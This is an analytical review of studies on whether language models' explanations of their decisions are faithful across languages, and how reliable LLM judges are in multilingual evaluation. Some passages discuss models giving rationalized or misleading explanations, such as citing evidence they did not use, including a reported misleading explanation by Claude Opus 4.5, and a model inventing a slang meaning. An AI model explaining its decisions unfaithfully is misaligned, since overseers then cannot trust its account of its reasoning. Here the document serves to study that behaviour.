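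span agreement = 2 × |M ∩ H| / (|M| + |H|)

It is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share nothing. The other two measures require running the model again on an altered text. Comprehensiveness is the share of texts whose label changes when the researchers hide the cited words. Sufficiency is the share whose label stays the same when they hide everything else. If f(x) is the model's label for text x, and N is the number of texts:

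comprehensiveness = (number of texts where f(x without M) ≠ f(x)) / N

sufficiency = (number of texts where f(M alone) = f(x)) / N

Suppose a model sorts messages to a landlord into "urgent" and "routine". One message, translated here into English, reads "Water is pouring through the ceiling and the lights are sparking". The model labels it urgent, and a person marks the first six words as the reason. The model's explanation in the tenant's language cites "pouring through the ceiling" and "lights are sparking", but its English explanation cites only "Water is pouring through the ceiling".

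| | Native explanation | English explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Words cited | 7 | 6 |
| Cited words that the person also marked | 4 | 6 |
| Span agreement | 2 × 4 / (7 + 6) = 0.62 | 2 × 6 / (6 + 6) = 1 |
| Label with the cited words hidden | Routine | Urgent |
| Comprehensiveness | 1 | 0 |
| Label with only the cited words visible | Urgent | Urgent |
| Sufficiency | 1 | 1 |

The English explanation matches the person's reasons perfectly, but hiding the words it cites does not change the decision. For a single text, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each only be 0 or 1. If hiding the evidence changed the label for 46 of 100 messages, comprehensiveness would be 0.46.

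*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), an English benchmark, had measured comprehensiveness by how much the model's probability for its label falls when the evidence is hidden. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55 but the label stays the same, the *ERASER* score is 0.40, while Banerjee and colleagues' score, which counts changed labels, is 0. Counting changed labels is easier to understand, but it misses drops in probability that leave the label unchanged.

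### What changed when the model explained itself in English

These are Qwen's results on the inference task, going from native explanations to English ones:

| Language of the text | Span agreement | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.597 → 0.516 | 0.577 → 0.507 | 0.341 → 0.409 | 0.823 → 0.819 |
| Hindi | 0.417 → 0.467 | 0.719 → 0.461 | 0.253 → 0.387 | 0.811 → 0.806 |
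| Arabic | 0.500 → 0.538 | 0.659 → 0.484 | 0.279 → 0.402 | 0.818 → 0.814 |
| Bengali | 0.375 → 0.507 | 0.488 → 0.419 | 0.398 → 0.451 | 0.794 → 0.789 |

With the instruction to use English, Qwen's evidence for Hindi, Arabic and Bengali texts became more like the human rationales, but hiding that evidence changed the label less often. Accuracy hardly changed, so the instruction had not made Qwen noticeably worse at understanding the texts.

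Across three tasks, four languages and two models, there are 24 such comparisons. Comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose in all of them, while span agreement rose in 16. The average changes for each task were:

| Task | Comparisons where span agreement rose | Span agreement | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 6 of 8 | +0.08 | −0.11 | +0.08 |
| Fact-checking | 6 of 8 | +0.01 | −0.24 | +0.15 |
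| Hate speech | 4 of 8 | −0.02 | −0.08 | +0.06 |

The largest relative drop in comprehensiveness was for Qwen on Hindi fact-checking, from 0.579 to 0.101. The changes in comprehensiveness were statistically significant in 19 of the 24 comparisons, with most of the exceptions in Bengali. The wording of the prompt is unlikely to explain these changes. Across five versions of the prompt, Qwen's comprehensiveness on Hindi inference typically varied by about 0.03, much less than the drop of 0.258.

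Span agreement on Chinese texts often went against the pattern, falling for Qwen on inference and for both models on fact-checking. Llama's span agreement on Chinese inference rose from 0.129 to 0.379, the largest rise in the study. But 0.129 is suspiciously low given that Qwen scored 0.597 on the same texts, so Llama may have had a particular problem citing Chinese evidence.

For hate speech, Banerjee and colleagues conclude that English explanations are worse on both comprehensiveness and span agreement. Comprehensiveness fell in every comparison, but span agreement fell in only half of them, and the average drop was small.

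The team had expected condition A, with English texts and English explanations, to give an approximate upper limit on quality, but on fact-checking it didn't. English explanations were not an especially good standard even for English texts. Qwen's comprehensiveness was 0.271 for English texts that it explained in English, compared with 0.931 for Chinese texts that it explained in Chinese.

### Choosing the less faithful explanation

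When Qwen explains its inferences about Arabic texts, its span agreement is higher in English (0.538) than in Arabic (0.500). But hiding the evidence changes Qwen's label 48% of the time when it explains itself in English and 66% of the time when it uses Arabic. If comprehensiveness is a good guide to faithfulness, a developer who chose the explanation language by span agreement would choose the less faithful explanations.

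Human raters and language-model judges can make the same mistake, because reading an explanation tests only its plausibility.

The evidence that people find the English explanations more convincing is indirect. Three bilingual raters per language scored 100 explanations per condition from 1 to 5 on how convincing they were. Their ratings correlated with span agreement at 0.67, so span agreement is a reasonable but imperfect guide to plausibility. The paper does not give the average ratings for native and English explanations, which would be direct evidence.

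### How much the drop in comprehensiveness proves

Banerjee and colleagues interpret low comprehensiveness combined with high sufficiency as a sign of rationalization, meaning that the model cites words that would justify its decision but that it did not need. This is plausible, but there are other explanations.

A text can contain more than one good reason for a label. In the message to the landlord, hiding the words about the ceiling still leaves the mention of sparking lights, which is enough to label the message urgent. The model may have used both reasons and mentioned only one. Its explanation would then be incomplete, which is a less serious fault than citing a reason it did not use.

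Another possibility is that the instruction to use English made the models less sensitive to missing words in general. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both depend on how often the label changes when the researchers hide part of the text. With English explanations, Qwen changed its labels for Hindi inference texts 46% of the time instead of 72% when the researchers hid the evidence, and 61% instead of 75% when they hid everything else. A model that was less likely to change its labels in general would produce both results, whatever evidence it cited. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen words would help distinguish these possibilities, but the paper reports no such test. The length of the evidence is a less likely cause, because citing more words should usually improve both scores and citing fewer should worsen both.

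The paper's main example of a "deceptive" explanation is also not a clear case of evidence that looks better while being worse. In the example, a Hindi text describes a woman who takes an umbrella because it is raining. When Qwen explained its decision in Hindi, it cited the rain and the umbrella, and hiding both changed the label. When it explained the decision in English, it cited only the rain, and hiding that did not change the label. Span agreement was also lower in English, at 0.50 compared with 0.67 in Hindi, so the English evidence did not look better on that measure.

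Banerjee and colleagues estimate that the deceptive pattern, in which span agreement rises and comprehensiveness falls, accounted for 41% of Qwen's inference cases, and that both measures fell in another 22%. These estimates don't fit the main results. If comprehensiveness had fallen for 63% of texts and risen for the 19% in the two remaining patterns, the average would have dropped by 0.44, but it dropped by only 0.14. The estimates may cover only a selection of texts, so they are a poor guide to how common each pattern is.

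All three measures also evaluate the evidence the model cites, not what it writes about that evidence. A model could cite poor evidence and still describe its reasons accurately, or the reverse.

Finally, the models are small, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best models of 2026. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives some reason to expect more faithful explanations from stronger models. It tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps other models predict what it will do in similar cases. The best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Weak models explained themselves less faithfully, but beyond a modest level of ability, larger models were not reliably more faithful. Claude Opus 4.5 still gave a highly misleading explanation of its choice in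 one dilemma about pedestrians. The effect of English might therefore be smaller in current models, but someone needs to repeat the experiment with them to find out.

### Whose reasons the models matched

The team produced its Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali texts by translating English ones with the model NLLB-200. Two bilingual annotators checked 50 translations in each language and found that between 86% (Bengali) and 92% (Chinese) fully preserved the meaning. The translations are probably good enough for comparing native and English explanations, since both conditions use the same texts and therefore contain the same translation errors.

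The human rationales are a bigger problem, because they also came from English, and nobody asked Hindi speakers which words in the Hindi texts mattered. The annotators for *FEVER* (2018), the source of the fact-checking task, were all native speakers of American English. For *HateXplain*, the source of the hate-speech task, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) paid online workers to label English posts from Twitter and Gab and highlight the words that justified each label. The workers agreed only moderately on the labels (0.46 on a measure similar to kappa).

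A rise in span agreement may therefore mean that a model told to write in English picks the words an English-speaking annotator would pick. That would be a real effect of the instruction, but it wouldn't show that the evidence suits a Hindi reader better. The bilingual raters' judgments ease this concern somewhat, although people who read English well may share some of the English annotators' expectations.

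A further complication is that the inference task's source, *e-SNLI* (2018), includes both the words that annotators highlighted and the explanations they wrote. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe the strict rules that annotators followed. For example, if neither sentence settled whether the other was true, they could highlight words only in the second one. DeYoung and colleagues used the highlighted words as the human rationale. Banerjee and colleagues instead translated the written explanations and searched for words that also appeared in the translated text.

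Exact matching like this can pick out the wrong words. In the Hindi umbrella example, *isliye* ("therefore") counts as part of the human rationale because it appears in both the explanation and the text. The explanation's word for "taking" (*lene*) doesn't count, because the text has the form for "took" (*liya*). On inference, the method matched 72% of the words in the English rationales but only 47% in Arabic, where words change form more. A lower score in Arabic than in English may therefore reflect Arabic grammar rather than worse evidence.

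The team argues that this makes its scores too low but doesn't create the pattern it found. To support this, it used a second measure that compares meanings instead of exact words, which moved in the same direction as span agreement in about 88% of cases. This largely resolves the concern about grammar, but it doesn't help determine whose reasons the models matched, because the second measure used the same translated rationales.

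Translation also weakens Banerjee and colleagues' account of the hate-speech results. They suggest that English explanations lose slang and culturally specific expressions. In one Chinese example, Llama cited an ethnic slur as evidence when it explained itself in Chinese but left it out when it used English. However, the posts had been translated from English, so they probably contained few of the insults that Chinese or Hindi speakers would have chosen.

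### Reasons marked by Hindi and Telugu speakers

*X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) uses posts that people wrote in Hindi and Telugu, as well as English posts. Three native-language experts marked the hateful words in each of 6,004 Hindi, 4,492 Telugu and 6,334 English posts. One Hindi post says that anyone who feels offended should comment, since dogs are allowed to bark. The annotators marked the Hindi expressions for feeling offended, dogs and barking, but three language models marked only "dogs" out of these. An English-speaking annotator working from the translation might well have missed "feels offended" too, because it isn't an insult in English. A rationale translated from English can leave out the words that a Hindi speaker finds most offensive.

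Native annotators reached only moderate to substantial agreement in the first rounds, so the team gave them more guidance and had them mark the posts again. The final kappas were 0.83 for Hindi, 0.81 for Telugu and 0.85 for English. The extra guidance made the markings more consistent, but it may also have removed some real differences of opinion among Hindi speakers.

The models did not consistently match people best in English. On the same kind of overlap score as span agreement, GPT-4o scored 0.46 in English and 0.39 in both Hindi and Telugu, while Llama 3.1 scored 0.40 in English, 0.43 in Hindi and 0.52 in Telugu. But the Telugu posts averaged only 6.5 words, of which annotators marked about 3.1. Based on these averages, a model that marked every word would score roughly 2 × 3.1 / (6.5 + 3.1) = 0.65, higher than the best system in the study (0.62). In Hindi, where the posts averaged 18.8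 words, marking every word would score only about 0.30. Scores in different languages are hard to compare unless the texts are of similar length, which is one advantage of using translations.

Imperfect overlap is also normal between people. In *MFTCXplain* (2025), pairs of annotators marked the words that expressed moral views in Portuguese tweets, and their overlap was 0.63 to 0.70. Qwen's 0.597 for Chinese inference may therefore be close to the best we can expect, although the tasks differ.

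Rehman and colleagues did not vary the language of the explanation, so their study can't confirm or refute the effect of English. They had native rationales, but their Hindi, Telugu and English posts had different content. Banerjee and colleagues used matching texts but had no native rationales.

In *Are Multilingual Sentiment Models Equally Right for the Right Reasons?*, Jørgensen, Caccavale and colleagues (2022) machine-translated 250 sentences from English film reviews into Danish and Italian, then corrected the translations by hand. Native speakers of each language marked the words that made a review positive or negative. Other people guessed the sentiment correctly 82% of the time with these words highlighted and 70% without. One of the two models tested was always most accurate on English, but its agreement with the words speakers had marked was no higher in English than in the other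 languages. The study covered three related European languages and older models, so its results may not hold for Hindi or Bengali.

Its method would transfer easily, though. Researchers could correct the Hindi translations by hand, ask Hindi speakers to mark the reasons, and compare the evidence Qwen gives in its Hindi and English explanations. If explaining in English still raised span agreement, closeness to English-speaking annotators could not be the whole cause.

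Banerjee and colleagues advise companies to check a model's faithfulness in the language of the text and to treat English explanations as summaries. This advice is sensible even if the effect proves smaller than they found, because checking in the original language takes little work once the tests exist. An auditor who can't read Hindi could ask the model to explain its decision in Hindi and then have the explanation translated. The model would then select its evidence without being told to write in English, although the team did not test whether this works.

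## Rating explanations of mixed-language messages and idioms

A model can cite the right words from a text and still misunderstand them, so measures like span agreement are not enough. Someone who knows what the text meant to the people who wrote it also has to read the explanation. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* took this approach with WhatsApp messages from young people living with HIV in informal settlements in Nairobi. They belonged to two health groups moderated by a medical facilitator. They wrote in English, Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi youth slang that blends Swahili, English and local languages, often switching between them within a message.

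The models had to label each message positive, negative or neutral and explain the label. Two Kenyans aged 20 to 24, fluent in all three languages, had already labeled the 6,197 messages and disagreed on only 76. They had met regularly to discuss difficult cases, which probably raised their agreement. They still disagreed on "U can't see the future but God can", which one annotator read as a neutral remark and the other as reassurance.

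### A put-down that looks like advice

One message reads "Kama hauko shule shindaapo", which translates as "If you are not in school, stay there". People in Nairobi can use this as a put-down, to tell someone who isn't in school to stay out of the discussion. An outsider could easily take it for practical advice.

In *Beyond Metrics*, an earlier study of the same chats, Ochieng, Gumma and colleagues (2024) gave this message to seven models. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo translated it correctly, but both interpreted it as advice and so labeled it neutral. Three other models gave the correct label, negative, for the wrong reasons. Llama-2, for example, interpreted the message as sadness that school was closed. Scoring only the labels would rank these three models above the two that translated the message correctly, although none of the seven identified the put-down.

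Labels also depend on how researchers define them. The annotators in the earlier study called 94% of messages neutral, so a model that always answered "neutral" would have been right 94% of the time. In *Reasoning Beyond Labels*, which defined "positive" more broadly and kept very short messages such as "Hahaha", the neutral share was 75% among messages on which the annotators agreed.

### Four yes-or-no questions

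For the main test, two annotators rated 480 explanations. Of these, 180 were for messages whose label was agreed, 120 were for messages that had divided the annotators, and 180 were for messages that GPT-4 had rewritten to reverse their sentiment. They answered yes or no to four questions:

- **Faithfulness:** does the explanation accurately reflect the message and how it led to the label?
- **Contextual appropriateness:** does it show awareness of the cultural, social or linguistic context?
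- **Logical coherence:** is it consistent, and does it support the label?
- **Clarity and completeness:** is it clear, specific and sufficient?

Raters can't see how a model reached its label, so "faithfulness" here mostly means accuracy about the message.

These are the scores for messages with an agreed label, where 1 means that every explanation passed:

| Model | Faithfulness | Contextual appropriateness | Logical coherence | Clarity and completeness |
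|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Phi-4 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

*Reasoning Beyond Labels* does not specify whether these scores came from the annotators, from GPT-4 as a judge, or from both. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/60, so the gaps between the top three models probably amount to one or two verdicts. Mistral-7B is much further behind. It came last on three of the four criteria, although its labels were as accurate as GPT-4-32k's.

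### What contextual appropriateness adds

Rubrik's appropriateness criterion measures whether an explanation suits its reader, while contextual appropriateness measures whether the model correctly interpreted the people it was reading about. GPT-4's explanation of the put-down would offend nobody, but it misinterprets the writer.

Coherence can't replace contextual appropriateness as a criterion. Mistral-7B scored 0.85 on coherence and 0.65 on contextual appropriateness, so at least a fifth of its explanations were coherent but showed too little awareness of the context. However, each model's scores on faithfulness and contextual appropriateness were within about 0.03 of each other, so adding contextual appropriateness may have contributed little for these messages. The averages could also match by coincidence, with different explanations failing each criterion. Checking this would require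 the verdicts on individual explanations.

On the rewritten messages, OpenChat-3.5 scored 0.59 on faithfulness but 0.81 on contextual appropriateness, and LLaMA-3-8B scored 0.70 and 0.90. One likely reason for the gap is that GPT-4 often turned slang into English or standard Swahili when it rewrote a message, which left less local context for a model to miss.

The criterion also requires awareness, which a model can appear to have when it doesn't. One message in the earlier study ends with "gud 9t", meaning "good night". The message was negative because the writer was bored, and Ochieng and colleagues report that Gemma-7b labeled it correctly, but its explanation described "9t" as a common way to express feeling sick in Sheng. A grader who doesn't know Sheng might credit the explanation with local knowledge, though Gemma had made up the meaning.

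### Whether the other criteria change too

Two graders might score GPT-4's explanation of the put-down, one relying on an English translation and the other on knowledge of how young people in Nairobi talk.

| Criterion | Grader with a translation | Grader from Nairobi |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Met | Debatable |
| Contextual appropriateness | Met | Not met |
| Logical coherence | Met | Met |
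| Clarity and completeness | Met | Not met |

The explanation's faithfulness is debatable because GPT-4 reported the words accurately but not what the writer meant by them. The explanation seems complete to a grader who doesn't know that the message contained a put-down. It is coherent, because a message giving advice would be neutral.

But coherence can also depend on local knowledge. Another message reads "He is faithful all the time", which Kenyan Christians often say about God. Suppose a model explains that the message is positive because the writer is expressing religious faith. A grader who assumes that "he" is a boyfriend would not see how this follows from the message and might fail a correct explanation.

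One extra criterion is therefore not enough if the grader lacks the knowledge to apply the other three. A simple improvement would be to have someone from the community write down what each message meant, then give that note to every grader. If community members disagree about the meaning, the note could give both readings.

### Where GPT-4 differed from the annotators

As a judge, GPT-4 ranked the models in roughly the same order as the human annotators but gave higher ratings. The annotators were notably stricter on faithfulness and clarity, especially with the weaker models. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* doesn't report how often the two annotators agreed on the explanations, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 differed from them more than they differed from each other.

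GPT-4's instructions may explain some of its generosity. Under their rubric, the annotators had to fail an explanation that ignored relevant tone, language mixing or local expressions. GPT-4 only had to judge whether the explanation was "culturally and linguistically aware", which is an easier standard to meet. Its prompt also included no human translation or label, so it had to interpret each message itself. If it again misread the put-down as advice, it would presumably approve an explanation that made the same mistake.

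GPT-4 also graded explanations by two GPT-4 models, and *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* warns that judges tend to overrate text from the same model. This bias probably had little effect here, because the annotators also gave those explanations near-perfect scores.

The clearest figures come from a separate task, in which six people and GPT-4 judged 50 of the rewritten messages. People gave the messages 0.68 for naturalness, while GPT-4 gave them 0.97. People often objected to an exaggerated or harsh tone that GPT-4 accepted. People gave the rewrites 0.78 for preserving the original meaning, while GPT-4 gave them 0.58. The paper describes people as stricter about meaning too, which contradicts its figures.

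Other judges aren't always too generous. In *DIWALI* (2025), two small models gave texts adapted for Indian readers higher scores for cultural relevance than five human raters did. But in *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), which tested the newer GPT-5.2 as a judge of language-tutoring answers in ten African languages, the model mostly gave lower scores than native speakers did. The gap was smallest for coherence and naturalness. A developer therefore can't correct a judge's scores by subtracting a fixed amount from each one.

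Agreement can also vary widely between criteria, which a single average would hide. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with a human annotator on four criteria. Weighted kappa, which penalizes near misses less than large disagreements, was 0.83 on one criterion and between 0.10 and 0.26 on the other three.

*CURE* (2025) reports somewhat more encouraging results, with a judge's scores for answers about culture correlating with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.81. People and the judge still disagreed strongly on 78 of 400 answers. In about a third of those cases the judge missed an unstated cultural priority, and in about a quarter it confused length with logical consistency. So even a judge that does well overall may apply "coherent" in a way its developers did not intend.

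### Does an idiom's literal meaning belong in its explanation?

People who know a language well can also disagree about what an explanation should contain. In *CLIX*, Gluck, von der Wense and Pacheco (2025) had models explain English idioms in Spanish and German for people learning English. The models were explaining an English-speaking culture to readers from outside it, the reverse of the Nairobi study.

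Translating an idiom is often not enough. When the team asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for translations alone, annotators found 42% of the Spanish translations unnatural. The word-for-word translations that sounded natural mostly did so because Spanish had the same idiom.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's explanations of idioms were best when written in English first and then translated. Two native Spanish speakers, one from Europe and one from South America, rated its Spanish explanations from 1 to 5, with averages of 4.70 for fluency and 4.78 for accuracy. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was 0.642 for fluency but only 0.417 for accuracy. Like kappa, alpha can be low when almost every score is high, so the two raters may still have given the same score most of the time.

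The two raters disagreed for two main reasons. First, they spoke different varieties of Spanish, in which some words have different meanings or connotations. Second, one rater appeared to mark down explanations that began with an idiom's literal meaning and ended with its figurative one, while the other did not.

Suppose a model explains "putting all your eggs in one basket" like this (an invented example):

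> To place all of one's eggs in a single container. It means to risk everything on one plan.

The rubric gives 2 out of 5 to an explanation that misses the figurative meaning and refers to the literal words "when inappropriate", for instance by mentioning chickens. It gives the top score to one that closely matches the reference explanation. The invented example mentions eggs but also gives the right meaning, so a rater could justify a low or a high score. The rubric doesn't specify when referring to the literal words is appropriate.

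The reference explanations don't settle the matter either. The one for "cheek by jowl" gives the figurative meaning, very close together, and then adds that the cheek and the jowl are close together on the face. Gluck and colleagues also wanted to allow explanations that included a phrase's origin. The stricter rater may have objected only to the literal meaning coming first, as an American teacher might object to a pupil who takes a long time to reach the point.

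Both raters had a reasonable view. A learner stuck on a sentence needs the figurative meaning quickly, while one trying to remember the idiom may find the image of eggs in a basket helpful. The team could have resolved the disagreement by telling the raters which learner to imagine, or by adding a line about literal meanings to the rubric. It added a similar line for fluency, instructing raters not to treat examples as inefficient communication.

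The study had only one rater from South America and one from Spain, so it can't show whether their disagreement about literal meanings reflects a cultural difference or just a difference between two people.

### Two annotators and a yes-or-no scale

The Nairobi study has the same problem. Two annotators can catch many misreadings, but they are too few to tell an unusual opinion from a common one. Young people in Nairobi may well disagree about how rude a message is, and older Kenyans might rate it differently from any of them.

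Yes-or-no scores also hide partial successes. GPT-4 translated the put-down correctly but missed its tone, while Llama-2 got both the translation and the reason wrong. Both explanations could get a 0 for contextual appropriateness, even though GPT-4's would be far more useful to a facilitator who doesn't speak Swahili. *JuICE* (2026) uses a more informative design. People mark the exact words in an answer that contain a cultural or linguistic error, and researchers test whether judges find the same ones.

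GPT-4, the judge in the Nairobi study, is also old by late 2026, as are the models it graded. A current model might recognize the put-down, so GPT-4's lenient scoring is weak evidence about today's judges. But the rubric would be less useful for grading better models, because GPT-4-Turbo already scored 1.00 on all four criteria for the messages that had divided the annotators. A grader would need harder messages or finer scores to find any difference between two current models.

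## The same answers judged in many languages

The Nairobi study could not show whether a judge would treat the same content differently in another language. A test of this requires parallel items, which have the same meaning in several languages. If a judge accepts a math answer in Spanish and rejects its translation into Thai, one of the two verdicts is probably wrong.

### Each language as a rater

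Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five language models as judges on parallel items in 25 languages, though no single task covered all 25. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B, which its developers trained specifically for multilingual use. They judged answers to questions about a passage, solutions to math problems, translations, summaries, and the next line of a conversation. The models labeled each answer correct or incorrect in one version of the test and graded it from 1 to 5 in the other.

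Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, treating each language as a separate rater. For example, if a judge accepts the same math answer in eight of ten languages, its verdicts match in 29 of the 45 language pairs.

Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, but the kappas in their results average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. GPT-4o was the most consistent judge overall, and its highest kappa was 0.54, on yes-or-no verdicts about summaries.

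Judges' verdicts were usually more consistent with their English ones in European languages than in languages with little training data. On the passage questions, the kappa between English verdicts and those in Spanish and German ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On math, the kappa between English and Telugu fell as low as 0.002. But Fu and Liu also count Arabic among the weak, low-resource languages, though it has plenty of data, so the amount of data may not fully explain the differences.

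### Why the kappas look so low

Parallel wrong answers are hard to find, and Fu and Liu used each dataset's reference answers, so every answer in this test was correct. A good judge would therefore say "correct" almost every time, and when one verdict is so common, kappa can be low even if agreement is high. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 97.7% of the answers to the passage questions, so the agreement expected by chance was 0.977² + 0.023² = 0.955. With a kappa of 0.14, its verdicts in two languages must have matched about 96% of the time (0.955 + 0.14 × 0.045 = 0.96).

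The same calculation for other judges and tasks gives:

| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Kappa | Agreement between two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, passage questions | 98% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, math | 85% | 0.24 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 66% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3, translations | 54% | 0.15 | 58% |

The judge with the highest kappa in the study gave different verdicts in two languages about a fifth of the time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a much lower kappa, did so only 4% of the time. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* also scored reference answers and notes that kappa falls toward zero on them even when raw agreement is high.

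The low kappas are still informative. GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected few correct answers, but the ones it rejected mostly differed between languages. Llama's 58% is also poor. The test can't show whether the judges notice wrong answers equally well in every language, because it included no wrong answers.

### Training, size and voting

Fu and Liu conclude that neither multilingual training nor a larger model directly improves consistency. Their evidence on training comes from one model, Aya, whose average kappa on yes-or-no verdicts (0.27) was about the same as Qwen's. But Aya has less than half as many parameters as Qwen, so its multilingual training may have helped. A proper test would compare the same model with and without that training.

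Qwen models from 7 to 72 billion parameters showed no steady trend in consistency as size increased, and the 14-billion version was more consistent than the largest one on translations. The largest Aya model was more consistent than the smaller ones, but only slightly on translations. *Lost in Translation* also found that the size of judges that read images as well as text was a poor predictor of how well they handle different languages. So developers can't assume that a bigger judge will be more consistent, though size may still help in some cases.

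Fu and Liu also varied GPT-4o's grading instructions. Asking for a brief explanation with each grade raised its kappa on the passage questions from 0.25 to 0.32. Replacing the general rubric with one that described every grade in detail then lowered it to 0.22. The differences on translations were small. These results come from only one judge, but they suggest that a longer rubric may not fix inconsistency.

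As a remedy, they propose an ensemble in which Llama, Qwen and Aya each judge an answer and the majority verdict counts. On the passage questions, the ensemble's kappa for yes-or-no verdicts was 0.32, compared with 0.07 for Llama, the least consistent of the three, but Qwen alone scored 0.36. Across the five tasks, the ensemble averaged 0.29 on yes-or-no verdicts and Qwen 0.27, while on grades the ensemble averaged 0.20 and Qwen 0.21. Voting therefore mainly helps developers who don't already know which judge is best, by protecting them from picking the worst.

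### Moving a comparison into Chinese

*Does the Judge Prefer English?* avoids the problem of having only correct answers. Its test, Judge-LS, uses 419 items from an English benchmark, each with an instruction and two answers, one of which follows the instruction better. GPT-4.1 Mini was told to keep all the mistakes when it translated every item into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Four judges then chose between the two answers, seeing each pair in both orders.

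| Judge | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Chinese | Verdicts that changed in Chinese | Verdicts that changed in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5% | 74.0% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 86.5% | 11.1% | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.5% | 83.3% | 11.1% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 77.9% | 71.7% | 14.4% | 12.9% |

When the items were in Chinese, about 14.1% of GPT-4.1 Mini's verdicts switched between right and wrong, and its accuracy fell by 6.2 points. So roughly 10% of its verdicts went from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right.

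The judges were not simply favoring English. When they compared a good English answer with its Chinese translation, they called it a tie 82% to 98% of the time, and otherwise picked the Chinese version more often.

Some of the verdicts may have changed for reasons that have little to do with language. Even in English, swapping the order of the two answers changed the judges' choice 12.1% of the time on average, so many of these verdicts were already unstable. Order mattered more in Chinese (14.9%) and most in the mixture (18.1%). The drop in accuracy is better evidence of a language effect than the flip rate, because instability alone should reduce accuracy equally in English and Chinese.

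Another possibility is that the translations changed which answer was better, for instance by correcting a mistake in the worse one. No bilingual person checked the translations. An automatic check flagged 19 items as risky, and excluding them lowered the flip rates only slightly, to between 9.1% and 13.8%.

### How a 10% flip rate can reorder two systems

Suppose a company compares two chatbots, A and B, on 500 questions. A language model judging in English picks A's answer 260 times and B's 240 times. The company then translates everything into Chinese, and 50 of the verdicts (10%) flip.

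If 26 of A's wins go to B and 24 of B's wins go to A, A still leads by 258 to 242. But if 32 of A's wins go to B and 18 of B's go to A, B leads by 254 to 246. The company would then choose a different chatbot, even though 90% of the verdicts stayed the same.

If every verdict has an independent 10% chance of flipping, the risk that B overtakes A depends on the size of A's lead:

| A's wins out of 500 in English | Chance that B leads after the flips |
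|---|---|
| 255 | about 25% |
| 260 | about 10% |
| 270 | under 1% |

Random flips are therefore a problem mainly for close contests. Flips that mostly go in one direction are more dangerous, and they could easily arise if, for example, A's answers rely on English wordplay that a translator can't preserve.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues found in *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators* that when judges score answers one at a time, their scores are systematically biased by language. A judge with a fixed pass mark can therefore accept very different shares of answers in different languages. Developers usually validate judges by how well they choose between two answers instead.

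### Customer-service dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian

Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, had six models write customer-service dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian instead of translating finished texts. The models worked from the same settings in each language, such as the industry and the customer's problem. GPT-5-mini then scored 100 dialogues per model in each language. If it ranked the models differently in Finnish and Hungarian, that might be a sign that its standards had shifted.

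They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The rankings for grammar, readability and fluency were stable, with taus of at least 0.70. They report that the coherence ranking was unstable, with a tau of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. The ranking for "label recovery", which measures how well the judge can work out the original settings from the dialogue, was also unstable.

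The coherence result would matter a lot for explanations, since Rubrik and the Nairobi rubric both have a coherence criterion. But it doesn't fit the average scores in the same paper:

| Model that wrote the dialogues | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
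| Command R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

By these averages, the models rank in almost the same order in all three languages. The top two swap places, but their averages differ by 0.02 or less, and the bottom two swap in Hungarian. A tau calculated from these averages would be above 0.8 for every pair of languages. Chung and Freienthal may have calculated theirs differently, but until someone explains why their tau doesn't match the averages, the claim that coherence judgments don't transfer is doubtful.

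The averages do support the finding on label recovery. GPT-4.1 Mini had the best score in Estonian (0.62) but one of the lower scores in Finnish (0.34), where Llama 3.3 came first. The judge may not be the cause, though, because a model that writes vaguely in Finnish gives it less information. Chung and Freienthal accept that they can't rule out differences in the dialogues themselves.

Three native Estonian speakers also rated 100 dialogues. They found 84% coherent but complained that many sounded translated or too formal. They agreed only modestly with one another, with kappas of 0.385 for coherence and 0.321 for fluency, so no judge could have matched all three.

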